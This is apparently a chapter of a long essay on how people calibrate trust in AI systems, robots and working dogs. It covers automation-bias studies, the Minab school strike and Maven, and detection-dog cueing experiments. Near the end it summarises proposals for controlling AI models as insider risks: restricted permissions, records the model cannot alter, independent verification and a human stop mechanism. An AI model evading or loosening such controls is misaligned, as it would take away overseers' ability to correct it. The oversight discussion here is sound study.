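An operator can become complacent through sensible reasoning. Suppose she starts out knowing nothing about a machine and estimates its reliability with Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes in a row. In the earlier checking example, checking was no longer worthwhile once the machine's chance of being right exceeded 97.5%. Her estimate first passes that level after 39 straight successes, and she would then stop checking.

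Her evidence would be weaker than it looked. Checks in that example caught only 80% of errors, so a machine that is wrong one time in twenty has about a 20% chance of passing 39 checks in a row. If all 39 cases were easy, she also learned little about how the machine handles hard ones. Once she stops checking, she no longer sees the errors that would change her mind.

*The Development of Overtrust* reproduces this trade-off with an imaginary pet-feeding robot. Participants pictured themselves on holiday while the robot fed their cat. They could call home to check on it, but they would then miss a jungle trip. The robot failed after a run of successful feedings, and the study counted anyone who skipped the check as having overtrusted it. That is a strict standard, because a person may know that the robot could fail and still think the risk worth taking.

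### Loss of trust after a visible error

People tend to lose trust faster than they gain it. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues in which failures lowered trust about 1.5 times as much as successes raised it. This figure needs some caution because Kalluri gives two different counts of the studies behind it.

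Even if every failure lowered trust 1.5 times as much as a success raised it, trust would still rise on balance in any machine that succeeded more than 60% of the time, because gains and losses cancel at 60% (0.6 × 1 = 0.4 × 1.5). This ratio cannot by itself explain why people abandon machines that are usually right. The kind of error probably matters too, because a mistake that no competent person would make suggests that the machine does not understand the task at all.

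*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes such a mistake in a study of 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI agents. On some questions, an agent could answer without asking its human teammates, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. One question began with a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. An agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, but the correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it for the rest of the game.

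Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their agents than they would have by leaving them active. Compared with the best timing in hindsight, 73% of muting decisions came too late, which meant teams tolerated a poor agent for too long. Another 18% came too early, by almost ten questions on average in a 20-question game, so teams lost a useful agent's help for much of the game.

The people in the smoke-filled building had also seen their robot fail but followed it anyway. One difference is that the trivia players could answer the questions themselves and had time between rounds to think about the agent's record. Someone who sees no good alternative may keep relying on a machine after losing trust in it.

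### Appearance and fluent speech

First impressions matter most when people don't know a machine's record, though a humanlike body may add little. In the laboratory experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, people were about as likely to follow a projected robot as a life-sized one in the room. In the online experiment, participants reversed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with an expressive humanoid, 68.9% with a machine that spoke but did not look human, and 65.1% with a machine that gave its verdicts only as text. People may have thought all three were suited to recognising images. A task that involves reading someone's intentions might give a humanlike machine a larger advantage.

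People find fluent text harder to discount. Gor and colleagues analysed the explanations that the AI agents wrote for their answers. A language model rated how well each explanation showed understanding of the question and coherent reasoning, and these ratings were good predictors of a correct answer. The players' choices correlated with more superficial features, such as quotations and wording that resembled the question. Only the use of specific evidence from the question was among the best predictors of both correct answers and players' choices. These correlations do not prove that quotations persuaded anyone.

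People trust machines less when the advice is moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, participants often doubted that an AI adviser understood morality, even when they agreed with its suggestion. None mentioned following it blindly. Their comments do not show whether the advice influenced them, because people who defer to a machine may sincerely believe they reached the same conclusion themselves.

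### Experience with AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it more wisely. The 9,000 participants were adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They classified aircraft as friendly or hostile by their wings and tails. They then received a suggestion, randomly right or wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

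People with a moderate background in AI relied on the AI most. They had a 25% chance of changing their answer after its suggestion, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it appears, because it shows a switch fraction, which includes changes prompted by correct advice. The upper end also rests on few people, since only 25 respondents answered both questions about AI correctly.

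Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice on the easier aircraft, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for civilians.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and AI training may explain the gap. Their analysis gives little support to the role of AI training, since after they controlled for other differences, a person's background in AI did not predict whether that person followed wrong advice. The cadets also took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI tools were much more familiar.

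### When underuse is the commoner error

Recent studies often find that people make too little use of AI. Kong and colleagues estimate that workers gave AI evidence only about 28% of the weight it deserved. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice (algorithm aversion) in 44.4% of trials and followed wrong advice in only 3.9%.

The first of those figures is probably far too high. It covers 516 trials, nearly all the easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice. The advice should have been correct in about 258 of them, and the study classes 229 trials as rejections of correct advice. But cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so correct advice must usually have matched the answer they had already given. The study appears to have counted cadets who kept a correct answer as having rejected the advice.

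The trivia tournament gives better evidence. On some questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw two AI agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 42.8% before the advice to 81.7% after it. Teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where it would have helped, and they switched to a wrong answer in 1.7% of the cases where their first answer was right.

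Both rates were low on average, but they rose sharply when an agent agreed with a mistaken team. If one agent repeated the team's wrong answer while the other was right, the team missed the correct answer 64.5% of the time. If both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams that had the correct answer abandoned it more than 10% of the time. Some strong teams underused the AI and some weak ones overused it, which is consistent with people judging a machine by their confidence in themselves.

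The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed. If machines improve while people's confidence in themselves stays the same, people will lose more by underusing machines. The remaining errors will also be rarer, so people will find it harder to stay alert for them.

### Stated confidence

In principle, a confidence score can reduce both overtrust and undertrust. A low score should make an operator check a doubtful output, and a high score should make her slower to reject a good one.

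The trivia teams got little benefit from the agents' confidence scores. When they chose an answer because of these scores, they were right only 52.3% of the time. On a question about which element lies midway between boron and fluorine, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, while another gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87%. Different people had built the agents, so their scores were not comparable.

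A better-calibrated confidence score does not solve the problem. Jain and colleagues showed people different parts of an AI system's fact-checking work. The system's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, seeing its verdict and score together made people more accurate when it was right. When it was wrong, they did worse than people with no help, even though the scores were all low. The display reduced undertrust but increased overtrust. Samu and colleagues review more encouraging results, in which some displays helped people compare their own judgment with the machine's certainty.

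General claims about reliability can also affect people whether or not they are true. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told it was still in testing. The description made little difference to the civilians of similar age. The experimenters had assigned right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions, so the description could not help cadets decide which advice to follow. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless treat the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration.

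### Explanations

Explanations often make operators more willing to accept a wrong answer, even though they should help operators find the flaw in it. Jain and colleagues compared several kinds of help on the same 280 sentences.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
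| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |
| The same, with a confidence score | 84% | Significantly lower than with no help |
| Two opposing AI arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

The full explanation reduced undertrust the most but was among the worst for overtrust. An explanation of a wrong answer is still an argument for it. A reader who does not know the facts can judge only whether the argument is coherent, and a language model can write a coherent argument for a false conclusion. The explanation also lets her skip a search that might have turned up contrary evidence. Quoted evidence without a verdict leaves her to draw the conclusion herself, which may be why it helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

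Average accuracy can hide this kind of harm. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, and the full explanation raised people's accuracy on them by 14.7 points. A drop of about 22.5 points on the remaining sentences would cancel that gain in the average. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same two changes would raise average accuracy by almost 13 points. A designer who looked only at the average would approve the explanation, even though it made people much worse at catching the AI's errors.

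With practice, the accuracy of unassisted raters across all sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7% in a later round. By then, quoted evidence no longer improved raters' work on the difficult sentences, and the full explanation with a confidence score made it worse. Help that suits beginners may therefore mislead them once they have learned the job.

Explanations can be more useful to groups. In one study that Samu and colleagues describe, explanations helped groups avoid following wrong advice, but the groups took longer to decide and were no better at accepting correct advice. The trivia teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question, which is another reason to prefer explanations that people can check.

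### Disclosure of known limits

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested disclosure with 418 UK adults, who rated an AI system's assessments of skin lesions. One group learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the result. Other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both, and one group saw no examples.

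Disclosure affected how well trust in individual predictions matched the system's performance, but the effect was small and appeared in only some of the analyses. Whether people had seen good or bad examples made no difference. On average, the introduction accounted for about 3% of the variation in the gap between trust and performance, while the set of cases a person saw accounted for about 31%. Ventura and colleagues take the larger figure as a sign that people noticed differences in the system's quality. That does not follow, because the system performed better on some sets than on others, so the gap would have varied between sets even if everyone had given the same trust rating.

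Participants did not become better calibrated over 15 cases, but they never saw the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. Because the experiment measured trust rather than reliance, it cannot show whether disclosure would have led people to reject more of the wrong predictions or more of the right ones.

General warnings do little against overtrust. The robot in the kill-decision experiments said it could be wrong, and Jain and colleagues warned their raters in several places that the AI's information could be misleading. Neither warning prevented overreliance. Such warnings don't help the operator tell good outputs from bad, and if she takes them seriously, she may doubt every output. A specific warning, such as that a robot's gripper slips on wet surfaces, is more useful because she knows when it applies.

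### Asking for the person's judgment first

An operator who must answer before she sees the machine's advice has to look at the evidence herself, and she will notice when the machine disagrees with her. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think more analytically reduced overtrust. They suggest requiring people to deliberate for a set time before the advice appears, or showing it only on request.

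In their own experiments, all participants answered first, and most still deferred when the robot gave a different answer. Answering first does little to protect people who have no confidence in their answer.

Answering before seeing the machine's advice may also make undertrust worse, because people can become attached to an answer they have given. This is consistent with the trivia teams sticking to a wrong answer when one agent shared it. But every team answered first, so we cannot tell from the tournament whether they would have accepted correct advice more often if they had seen it at the start.

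### Prompts when reliance looks wrong

A system could also intervene when an operator seems to rely on it too much or too little. If she accepted an output that the system had rated as doubtful, it could prompt her to check it again. If she rejected one that was very likely correct, it could prompt her to give her reasons.

The evidence for such prompts is indirect. Samu and colleagues report that questions and feedback meant to make people reflect often lowered performance and trust because they required more effort. In other studies, feedback that helped people match their confidence to their accuracy reduced undertrust and improved results, but it also required more effort.

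The main difficulty is timing the prompts, because the system has to detect bad reliance without having the right answer. Suppose an operator relies on the system wrongly in 2% of her decisions, and it detects 80% of those cases but also interrupts 10% of her good decisions. About six of every seven prompts would then be false alarms, and she might learn to dismiss them all. Prompts also work poorly when the system assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, because it will prompt her if she rejects that answer but not if she accepts it.

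### Apology and repair after an error

Kalluri reviews experiments in which robots apologised, denied the error, explained it or promised to do better, with mixed results. Esterwood and Robert found that none of these strategies fully restored a robot's perceived trustworthiness after three failures. Apologies worked better on people who thought robots could feel emotion. In another study, robots that proactively acknowledged a failure kept 41% more trust than those that explained it only in response.

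These studies measure success by how much trust returns. This makes sense when a good machine has made a rare mistake and the operator has overreacted. But if the machine is no better than before, restoring the operator's trust produces overtrust. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found a robot more trustworthy when it made an obvious mistake and reacted with humanlike emotion than when it made no mistake and showed no emotion.

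After an error, the operator needs to know its cause, such as fog, so that she knows when to expect another, and an apology does not give her that information.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. Most public information about the cause comes from a September Bloomberg report that cited officials familiar with an internal Pentagon investigation.

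The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian military compound. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, satellite images showed walls and separate entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings in 2018. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility.

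The US military was using the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, to combine intelligence and prepare targets. Work that had taken staff hours now took minutes, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports officials' claim that some staff relied heavily on Maven and expected it to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, and no one from those teams reviewed the site.

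According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* also notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack a school.

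Both accounts could be true. Software can work as designed while its users trust it to do something it wasn't built to do. If the officials are right, staff had reason to trust Maven to gather records quickly, but not to flag outdated ones. They then took the absence of a warning as a sign that the target was sound, which is an error of omission.

It is less certain that this trust caused the strike. An officer who doubted the record could have seen the playground in satellite images, but she would have needed time to look, and the pace of the campaign left little. The same record might have misled hurried staff even without AI. The officials spoke anonymously about failures in their own institution, and Palantir has a commercial interest in defending its product. Only the full investigation could show what staff knew about Maven's limits and whether anyone had told them that it checked for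 stale intelligence. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military delayed its review of the intelligence. It adds that an independent investigation began in March, but its results were not yet out when the article was published.

Palantir has since added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies. The tools address the failure that the officials describe, but if they work well for months, staff will have reason to check less themselves and may become less likely to notice a bad record that the tools miss.

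## How handlers come to trust working animals

Most working dogs serve with one handler at a time. The handler cares for the dog, trains with it and learns how it behaves when it finds something. Eventually she relies on the dog for things she cannot check herself. Detection dogs, which find explosives or drugs by smell, offer the clearest view of this trust because researchers can hide a target and count how often a team finds it.

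### Learning to read one dog

The AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Training and Certification of Canine Detection of Explosives* (2021), a US standard, requires handler and dog to develop their bond through training, social interaction and daily care. The dog learns to search, to ignore distractions such as food, and to give a fixed signal, such as sitting, when it finds an explosive. The handler learns to direct the search and reward the dog, and must also study cognitive bias.

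Much of a handler's skill is in reading the dog. The dog's behaviour usually changes when it picks up a scent, before it gives its trained final signal, and the pattern may be unique to that dog. In interviews for *Insights from the field* (Sucher, Medrano and colleagues, 2026), one handler said that teams train for the final signal but the handler has to read the earlier change. Others said that training was as much for them as for the dog.

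DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, found signs that handlers overlook some of these changes. When handlers in professional teams called no alert at a hidden target, their dogs had still sniffed that spot about 9.5 seconds longer than a similar spot nearby, so the dogs had probably noticed the scent. Longer sniffing doesn't prove that a target is present, so a handler who treated it as proof would call more false alerts.

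### Certifying the pair

The standard certifies a named dog and handler as a pair for up to a year. A handler with two dogs must certify separately with each, and a dog that moves to a new handler needs a new certificate. The U.S. Navy's *OPNAVINST 5585.2B* (1997) likewise defined each team as one certified dog and one certified handler.

To pass, a team must find at least 90% of the hidden explosives and keep its false-alert rate at or below 10%. It must search at least ten bags or parcels, three rooms and ten vehicles, and take at least one further test, such as searching an aircraft or an open area. Some of the rooms must contain no explosives. The examiner cannot be someone who routinely trains the team. A team that fails must complete a documented plan to correct the fault before it tries again. After passing, a team must keep training for at least 16 hours a month.

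A pass is weaker evidence than the 90% mark suggests, because a test may contain few targets. Suppose it has one hide for each of the six mandatory explosives. A team must find all six to reach the mark, since one miss would put it at 83%. But a team that finds only 80% of explosives in the long run would still find all six about 26% of the time. The monthly training record therefore matters as much as the certificate.

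Working teams may fall well short of the standard. In *Explosive detection canines in the field*, Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025) tested 56 operational teams at three US sites, and none would have passed. Teams found between 41% and 62% of the targets in the standard's own searches, depending on the site. The site with the most correct alerts also had the most false ones, which suggests that some of its teams found more partly because they alerted more readily. Karpinsky and colleagues suspect that differences in training materials explain much of the variation. Some dogs had rarely encountered certain explosives, and others alerted to containers they had never seen.

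Many organisations use other tests. In a survey by Sucher and colleagues, 92% of explosives-dog handlers said they had to be certified, but only 14% said their dog held a certificate under this standard. About a quarter used no formal training guide. The survey had only 62 complete responses, from handlers recruited through social media and professional associations.

### Familiarity, good will and affection

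Handlers trust their dogs largely because they can predict what the dogs will do. They do not know how a dog's nose and brain turn a few molecules into a decision to sit, and some of the handlers interviewed held beliefs about how odours move and decay that research does not support. They could still predict their dogs' behaviour because they had watched the dogs search hundreds of times.

A handler's knowledge of a dog covers only the conditions in which the handler has seen it work. One dog in the field trials alerted to an unfamiliar scent container, and its handler thought it was reacting to the novelty. Some handlers suspected that their dogs had learned in training to expect a reward for finding anything unusual. The handler of such a dog could predict its behavior well during ordinary practice but be wrong when someone used a new kind of container.

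Handlers also believe that the dog is trying to help. One handler said that a firearm fires the same way for anyone, but a dog gives its full effort only where there is an emotional connection. But a detection dog also works for a reward, such as a toy, and its interests can diverge from the handler's. In the experiment by DeChant and colleagues, amateur sport dogs gave false alerts about 20 seconds later in a search than correct ones. The researchers suggest that a dog that has found nothing may alert to get its reward, though they did not test this. A dog devoted to its handler could still do this, so its affection is weak evidence that a particular alert is right.

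The affection between handlers and dogs is mutual and can influence the search. One handler in the interviews said that when he becomes frustrated, the dog senses it and becomes frustrated too.

### Whether the bond improves the work

The most direct way to test whether a dog's performance depends on its handler is to give it a different one. *You Are Not My Handler!* compared how nine dogs performed with two handlers. With the second handler, the dogs found fewer targets and spent more time distracted, and three of the nine did not work at all. About 54% of their alerts were correct, compared with 81% with the first handler, but with so few dogs this difference could have been due to chance.

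Because the study used only two handlers, it cannot separate familiarity from skill. The second handler may have been worse at directing dogs. A better design would have each handler work with both familiar and unfamiliar dogs. Still, it is hard to explain why three dogs refused to work by a small difference in technique, and their refusal shows why organisations retrain and recertify a team when its handler changes.

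Studies of military dogs link more contact with handlers to better performance. *Behavioral and Cognitive Factors That Affect the Success of Scent Detection Dogs*, a review, describes a programme that increased this contact and whose dogs outperformed a control group, but the organisers had also chosen more sociable and less fearful dogs at purchase. In other studies, dogs that had more contact with their handlers, for example by living at their homes, were more obedient or performed better. Some of these studies relied on questionnaires, and handlers may be more willing to take home a dog that already behaves well.

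The bond probably helps a dog concentrate and helps a handler interpret the dog's behavior, but neither benefit guarantees that the handler will know when the dog is wrong.

### Guide dogs and the right to refuse

Guide dogs learn to disobey unsafe commands. A blind handler listens to the traffic, decides when to cross and tells the dog to go forward, but the dog should stay where it is if a car is coming. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience, and they also teach it for other hazards, such as the edge of a railway platform.

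The dog cannot explain its refusal. *Birds of a Different Feather Flock Together* (Cohen, Grimm and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual protocol at an obstacle, in which the dog stops and the handler investigates whether the cause is a wall, a stair or something else. The handler therefore accepts the stop before she knows why the dog stopped.

A handler is sensible to wait when her guide dog refuses to cross, even if many refusals turn out to be groundless. If stepping in front of a car is 10,000 times as bad for her as waiting, she should wait whenever the chance that the dog has noticed a real danger is above 1 in 10,000. The same reasoning doesn't justify treating the dog's willingness to walk as proof that the road is clear. She should keep listening to the traffic, so that an accident requires both of them to miss the car.

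A handler can trust a guide dog's refusals without deferring to it in everything. Some guide dogs become prone to pulling, and Cohen and colleagues note that their handlers learn to expect and counter this. The handler must therefore distinguish a dog that stops for a hazard from one that wants to go somewhere else. In the terms used earlier for trust in automation, the handler's trust needs functional specificity.

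A handler does not need to decide whether her dog refuses a command out of concern for her or because trainers rewarded it for stopping. Her view of its motives could still matter in an unfamiliar situation, because if she thinks the dog understands danger and wants to protect her, she may expect it to stop for hazards that nobody trained it to recognise.

A guide dog's refusal is valuable because the dog can notice a danger the handler has missed. A detection dog's alert is valuable for a similar reason, as long as the dog is responding to what it smells and not to what the handler believes.

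### The false-alert experiment

Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, tested whether a handler's beliefs could produce alerts. They had 18 certified teams from law-enforcement agencies search four rooms in a church, twice each. They told handlers that each room might contain up to three target scents and that red paper would mark a scent's location in two of the rooms. In fact, they had hidden no drugs or explosives, so every alert was an error.

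The university's press release, *Explosive- and drug-sniffing dog performance is affected by their handlers' beliefs* (2011), describes four rooms. One had nothing added, and another had red paper taped to a cabinet. In the third, the experimenter had hidden two sausages and two tennis balls to attract the dogs. The last had the same decoys, with red paper marking the spot.

Handlers reported 225 alerts in 144 searches. *Cueing and Probable Cause* (Ensminger and Papet, 2011) states that 85% of the searches produced at least one alert. One team apparently made no false alerts, so it accounted for more than a third of the searches that had none.

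The average number of alerts did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but in rooms with red paper, alerts clustered at the paper. Searches without any alert were more common in rooms without paper. Teams also alerted more often at the paper than at the hidden sausages and balls. The handlers' beliefs thus clearly affected where teams alerted. It is less clear how many of the 225 alerts those beliefs caused, because handlers expected scent in every room and Lit and colleagues had no comparison group of handlers who knew that the rooms might all be empty.

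A handler who expected scent by the cabinet might have cued the dog to alert by slowing down there or staring at it. She might also have mistaken ordinary sniffing for an alert, or reported one that the dog never gave. An observer recorded only what handlers reported, and nobody filmed the searches, so researchers cannot tell which of these happened.

Ensminger and Papet, a writer on police dogs and a dog-training executive, raised several objections:

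- **Leftover scent.** At the start of each day, an experimenter carried sealed bags of marijuana and gunpowder into every room and briefly set them down by the door. Some scent may have remained.
- **No clean comparison.** The researchers could have included a room that the drugs and gunpowder had never entered, but they did not.
- **Other smells.** The rooms held art supplies and a first-aid kit, and earlier dogs may have left saliva.
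- **An unusual situation.** Handlers had been told that scent was present. An officer at a traffic stop often has only a hunch.

Leftover scent could explain some of the alerts, but it cannot easily explain why they clustered at pieces of paper. No dog alerted at the doors where the bags had stood. The last objection limits how far the result applies to ordinary police work, though some officers do search with strong expectations. Ensminger and Papet themselves concluded that training and testing should always include some searches with no target.

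Many handlers reacted angrily. NPR's *Eliminating Police Bias When Handling Drug-Sniffing Dogs* (2017) reports that they felt duped and that Lit could not get them to cooperate in further research.

### Later work on what handlers know

A dog-sport blog, *is your k9 nose work dog working you* (2014), describes a second study in which handlers' beliefs increased false alerts, but not by a statistically significant amount. DeChant and colleagues provide fuller evidence. They asked 20 professional and 39 sport teams to search three areas, the first two with one target each and the third with none. Half the handlers knew that there were exactly two targets and that one area was empty, and the others didn't know how many targets there were.

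Among the sport teams, uninformed handlers spent 69 seconds longer in the blank area, and their dogs looked back at them about three times as often. But informing handlers made no measurable difference to false alerts in either kind of team. Overall, 40% of professional teams and 51% of sport teams gave a false alert in the blank area. Eight informed sport handlers had already found both targets and could work out that the last area was empty, but two of them still called an alert there.

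These results are compatible with those of Lit and colleagues, who led handlers to believe falsely that scent was present. DeChant and colleagues gave handlers either true information or none. Their informed handlers also reported expecting to find scent in the blank area about as much as the uninformed ones did, so the instructions may not have changed what people believed. With only ten professional teams in each group, DeChant and colleagues could easily have missed a real difference.

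False alerts by handlers who had reason to know better suggest that expectation is not the only cause. Some dogs alert when there is nothing to find, and some handlers overtrust the dog, accepting the alert against their own knowledge.

DeChant and colleagues also found similar accuracy whether a judge watched the search or the test was what they called double-blind. According to the script for handlers, the judge in the double-blind search knew where the scent was but would face a wall. That does not meet the AAFS standard, under which nobody present may know the answer. The judge was also a researcher who understood the danger of cueing, so the comparison shows that a careful judge may do no harm but leaves open whether an ordinary judge would influence the result.

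### Why nobody in the room should know

The danger of cueing an animal unintentionally has been known since the early 1900s, when a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small movements by people who knew the answer. According to the IAABC Foundation Journal's *How the Clever Hans Effect Leads to Errors in Canine Scent Detection*, Pfungst could not suppress these movements in himself even after discovering them. Dog handlers give similar cues when they stop near a hidden target, shorten the leash or turn their feet towards it.

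A handler who knows where the target is can make a poor dog look good. If the dog has learned to watch her, it will alert in the right place during practice, and she will trust it more. In the field, it will alert wherever she suspects something, even if she is wrong. Hiding the target's location from the handler alone does not fully solve the problem, because she or the dog may respond to an examiner who knows it.

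In a double-blind test, no one present knows where the scent is, so no one can give it away. One trainer hides the scent, writes down its location, seals the note in an envelope and leaves. The team then searches, and the handler records the dog's alerts before anyone opens the envelope. A team that still finds the scent reliably must be using something other than human cues.

The handler may still guess, so the hiding places also need to be unpredictable. Fred Helfers, a retired police dog handler, rolls dice to choose them for certification tests in the Pacific Northwest. Sometimes the dice leave several searches in a row without a target, which tests whether the handler can accept that the dog has found nothing. He told NPR that some new teams failed such a sequence because the handlers did not trust their dogs. They expected drugs, kept working the same car and perhaps saw an alert that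 wasn't there.

The AAFS standard recommends, but does not require, that at least one part of certification be double-blind and that teams take a double-blind test every six months.

Police work gives handlers poor feedback. When a search after an alert finds no drugs, the dog may have been wrong, or it may have smelled drugs that someone had removed. Explosives handlers get even less information, and one told Sucher and colleagues about searching 500 cars with nothing in any of them. Handlers therefore have to rely mainly on tests to learn how accurate their dogs are.

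Without independent tests, an officer can count his own suspicion twice. A police handler told NPR that his dog alerts about 99% of the time because officers already know what is in the car. Suppose that 60 of every 100 cars he searches contain drugs, and the dog alerts to all 60. To reach 99 alerts, it must also alert to 39 of the 40 clean cars. An alert therefore raises the chance of finding drugs only from 60% to about 61%, although the officer may feel that the dog has confirmed his judgment.

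### Danger and loss

A handler sends a dog to search for explosives because it can find what she cannot. She usually has to stay close enough to read its behaviour, so she shares some of the danger. A missed bomb could kill the people she is there to protect, which gives her a strong reason to send the dog even if she loves it.

If a handler's dog dies, she loses both a companion and a working partner. Another dog with an equally good nose would not immediately replace either, because she would have to learn its signals, build a new bond and certify again. A handler who wants her old dog back may be grieving, missing its skill, or both. The performance studies described above did not measure grief, so they cannot show whether deeply attached handlers hesitate to risk their dogs.

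Armed forces have not always taken handlers' attachment to their animals into account. The US military classed its dogs in Vietnam as equipment and left most of them behind when it withdrew. Since 2000, US law has allowed former handlers to adopt retired military dogs, so some partnerships can continue after the work ends, but this does not help handlers whose dogs are killed on duty.

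## Which parts of handler-animal trust carry over to AI systems

Dog handlers and people who supervise complex AI systems both rely on partners whose inner workings they cannot inspect. Researchers have used this similarity for more than a decade to suggest how people should work with robots. Wood goes further and argues that people who direct opaque AI systems should think of themselves as handlers.

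### The analogy since 2012

Billings, Schaefer and colleagues (2012) reviewed research on trust between humans and animals for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Human-Animal Trust as an Analog for Human-Robot Trust*. They hoped it could fill gaps in the scarce research on trust in robots, but it was scarce too. Their searches returned 166 articles, many of them about animal testing or funding bodies called "trusts", and they ended up with 22 sources. Ten of these were theoretical, and many mentioned trust only in passing. The sources dealt mainly with pets and horse riding, with one study of police dogs and one of sled dogs.

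Billings and colleagues found that trust in animals and trust in robots depended on similar factors, including people's experience, training and awareness of the situation, and the partner's predictability and performance. But the same list would fit trust in a colleague or a car, so it gives little reason to prefer animals as the model. They also sorted the animal research using a framework they had built for robots, which made parallels easier to find. They could only conjecture that parallels existed for false alarms, failure rates and transparency, because the animal sources did not cover them.

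*Human-Animal Teams As An Analog For Future Human-Robot Teams* (Phillips, Ososky and colleagues, 2012) describes a range of things that human-animal teams can do, as a guide for designing robots that act more like teammates than tools. *Human-Animal Teaming as a Model for Human-AI-Robot Teaming* (Lum, 2023) adds the psychological argument that people expect less of an animal than of another person, so they see its limits more clearly and may be less frustrated when it fails. People might therefore calibrate their trust better with robots that remind them of working animals.

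Lum compared robots to animals partly because neither can use natural language with their human teammates. This is still true of many bomb-disposal robots, but language-model agents now converse fluently. Users may therefore expect humanlike understanding from these agents, which is the mistake Lum hoped the comparison would prevent.

### Child soldiers, centaurs and insiders

Some writers have compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can kill but cannot bear full responsibility for it. Wood objects that the wrongness of using child soldiers distorts the discussion. He also thinks that terrified children are far less predictable than any weapon an army could lawfully use, since the law requires soldiers to be able to control a weapon's effects.

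Military writers increasingly prefer the image of a centaur, half human and half horse, for a person and machine fused into one fighter. Wood credits this model with improving human-machine teams but objects that it obscures how a machine can do things no human intended. For example, a pilot who thinks of a drone as an extra limb has little reason to ask what it will do when the radio link drops.

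Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed a more suspicious approach in his October 2026 essay *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*. He compares an AI model to a powerful insider, such as an employee with access to sensitive systems. Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models* quotes his reasoning that any capable actor with such access can make mistakes or be compromised without being malicious.

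NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) lists the essay's seven principles. Under these principles, a company decides for itself what the model may access and do, and the model cannot give itself more permissions. Every meaningful action leaves a record that the model cannot alter. A separate model or another independent mechanism helps verify high-impact recommendations, and an authorised person can stop the model mid-task.

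Wood wants the handler to know her machine well enough to sense when it is about to go wrong, but Nadella wants an organisation that stays safe even if nobody notices the warning signs. According to Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Warns AI Is Becoming An 'Insider Risk'*, he thinks the most trustworthy system will be the one that "enables us to trust the model the least".

Nadella's controls limit the damage a bad output can do, but an operator still has to decide which outputs to accept. If she responds to his warning by distrusting all of them, she will check everything, which in the earlier checking example cost more than checking nothing. She needs to know something about where the machine tends to fail, and Wood proposes a way she might learn this.

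### Wood's argument

Wood's case for treating operators as handlers has four steps:

1. Nobody can fully predict what an opaque and autonomous system will do.
2. People already work effectively and responsibly with animals, which are also opaque and sometimes disobey.
3. Familiarity makes this possible, more than any insight into how the animal's mind works.
4. People who direct opaque AI systems should therefore act as handlers, who get to know a system closely and answer for what it does.

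Wood illustrates the third step with two Labradors, a hunting retriever and a guide dog. When told to fetch, the retriever bolts for the object with little regard for obstacles, while the guide dog first makes sure its owner is safe. Someone who has trained with either dog knows how it will carry out the command, even without knowing anything about its brain. Wood thinks pilots and tank commanders similarly learn to sense when something is wrong with their vehicles.

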